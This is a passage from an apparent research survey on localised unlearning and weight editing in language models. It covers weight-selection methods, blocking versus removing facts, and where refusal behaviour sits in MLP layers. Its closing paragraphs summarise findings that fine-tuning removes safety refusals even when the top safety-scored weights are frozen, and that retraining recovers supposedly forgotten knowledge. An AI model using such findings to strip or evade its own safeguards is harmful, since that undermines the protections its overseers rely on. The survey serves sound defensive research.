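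The dependence on the training objective is easy to see in the results. Qian and colleagues selected weights under two closely related objectives, NPO, which trains the model to avoid the original answers, and SimNPO, a simplified version that needs no reference model. On the fictitious-author data, the two selections had an intersection over union of about 0.143, which means that they shared only a quarter of their groups. On the larger model from *LACUNA*, ten existing ways of selecting groups changed places when only the objective changed:

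| Selection method | Rank under NPO | Rank under SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 1 | 8 |
| MemFlex | 2 | 1 |
| WAGLE | 3 | 7 |
| FILA | 8 | 2 |
| Random | 9 | 10 |

Random selection did badly here, but on the fictitious-author data it beat seven of the nine other methods under both objectives, much as Lee and colleagues had found. The difference probably isn't due to better knowledge of where the model stored the personal data. Each group was one MLP unit's column of output weights, and Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so every column contained nearly the same share of them. Some columns may have absorbed more of the data during training, but the successful methods may also have found columns that respond well to the unlearning step.

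The evidence that the Intervention Score is the best way to choose where to edit is mixed. On the fictitious-author data, it beat random selection by only 0.003 and 0.002 under the two objectives, compared with leads of 0.13 and 0.29 over WAGLE. When combined with a check late in training that could replace some groups, it beat the three rival methods chosen for each objective on the *LACUNA* data. With gradient difference as the objective, five of eight existing methods did better on average. The case for scoring the planned edit is therefore stronger than the case for this particular formula.

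### Blocking a fact or removing it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that location matters. It distinguishes two stages in how a model recalls a fact. For example, when the model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal state. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

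Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the internal state after each layer, and selected the layers where accuracy rose quickly, to find the lookup layers. For more varied facts, they traced which MLPs fed the extraction components. They then trained the selected layers to give a different sport, and compared the result with training components found by causal tracing and similar methods, randomly chosen components, or the whole model. The localised and random selections had the same number of parameters.

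The edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to a new format. On multiple-choice questions, models with these edits gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

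A small model shows how two edits can look identical until someone tries to undo them. Suppose a model stores 100 facts in weights s₁ to s₁₀₀ and reads all of them out through one weight r. All the weights equal 1, and the measure of unwanted answers is

H = r·s₁ + r·s₂ + … + r·s₁₀₀ = 100

Zeroing r lowers H to 0, and so does zeroing all the s weights. But if r was zeroed and someone retrains the model on 50 of the facts, r recovers and the other 50 facts return too. If the s weights were zeroed instead, the same retraining restores only the 50 weights for those facts. A multiple-choice question may also use a different readout weight, and the model would then still retrieve the facts if r was zeroed, but not if the s weights were.

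A score that accurately predicts the effect of zeroing each weight ranks r far above the others, because zeroing r lowers H by 100 and zeroing any single s weight lowers it by only 1. That ranking suits someone who wants to stop the answers with the smallest edit, but not someone who wants the information to stay gone. Guo and colleagues argue similarly that, in real models, methods that trace effects on the output favour the shared extraction components, so edits based on these methods leave the information in the internal state. In their edited models, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

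Differences in what the studies tested explain most of the conflicting results. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured what models answer after an edit, and many sets of weights can change an answer, as the last section explained. The benefits of editing the right location appear mainly in tests that use a new format or try to recover the original information. Guo and colleagues agree that editing the components found by causal tracing often works no better than training the whole model, but they reply to Hase and colleagues that some kinds of localisation are more useful than others.

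However, their relearning result comes from only one editing task. On the others, retraining recovered the facts too easily or hardly at all, regardless of where the edit was made. When they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, instead of a selection of athletes, most edit locations gave similar results. Their method also requires a theory of how the model recalls a particular kind of fact, and nobody has a comparably detailed theory for most harmful behaviour.

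### From facts to harmful behaviour

The distinction between finding a behaviour and choosing an edit applies fully to safety editing, because it follows from the algebra. It also means that citing the negative results does not fully justify a poor importance score. When an edit zeroes weights, as *Antidote* does, a score that ranks null weights highly is still a bad guide.

The experimental results carry over less directly to safety editing. When editors change a fact, they know which answer should disappear and can choose where to insert the fact. Evidence about removing facts is mainly relevant to the knowledge behind a harmful answer, and much less to the tendency to comply. Even for that knowledge, the comparison is imperfect, because instructions for making a weapon involve many connected facts. An edit that only makes a model refuse leaves the knowledge in place, as zeroing r does.

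Some direct evidence on refusal comes from *Localizing Safety Alignment*, in which Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without the safety training. Copying all the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention weights. When they added the MLP weights in four-layer blocks, choosing the most helpful block each time, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six tests.

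In this experiment, copying blocks is both the test of location and the edit, so the results directly show where copying works, but not which weights to delete or train. The best blocks to copy also depended on which ones Zong and colleagues had already copied. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced refusals. The main tests used at most 30 prompts each, chosen because the two original models had responded to them differently, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

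Even a correct location can become outdated as training changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered for a task as they fine-tuned two language models, and found that the important attention components shifted much more than the MLP components. They associate attention with skills and MLPs with knowledge, and argue that localisation has looked successful partly because researchers tested it on knowledge. Localisation may therefore work better for facts than for skills. Refusal is hard to classify this way because it is a general habit rather than a piece of knowledge, but seems to depend mostly on MLP weights.

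An editor who trains in several stages can recompute the scores between stages, but the benefit may be small. Qian and colleagues reconsidered their selection after 160 of 200 training steps. In their main test with gradient difference, this improved six of twelve runs and left the others unchanged, with a median gain close to zero. No run could get worse because the procedure could always keep the original selection.

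Training can undo a model's safety even when the weights that score highest for it are frozen. When Wei and colleagues froze 48% of the weights, starting with those that scored highest for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples, 91% of harmful requests succeeded, the same share as without freezing. The two-weight example at the start of this section suggests that this happens because training can use a weight that contributes nothing to refusal now, so a score for current contribution can't identify every weight that needs protection. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, likewise found in six models that freezing the layers where they could restore refusal did not preserve it against a larger harmful dataset, although it could help when the data contained only a few harmful examples.
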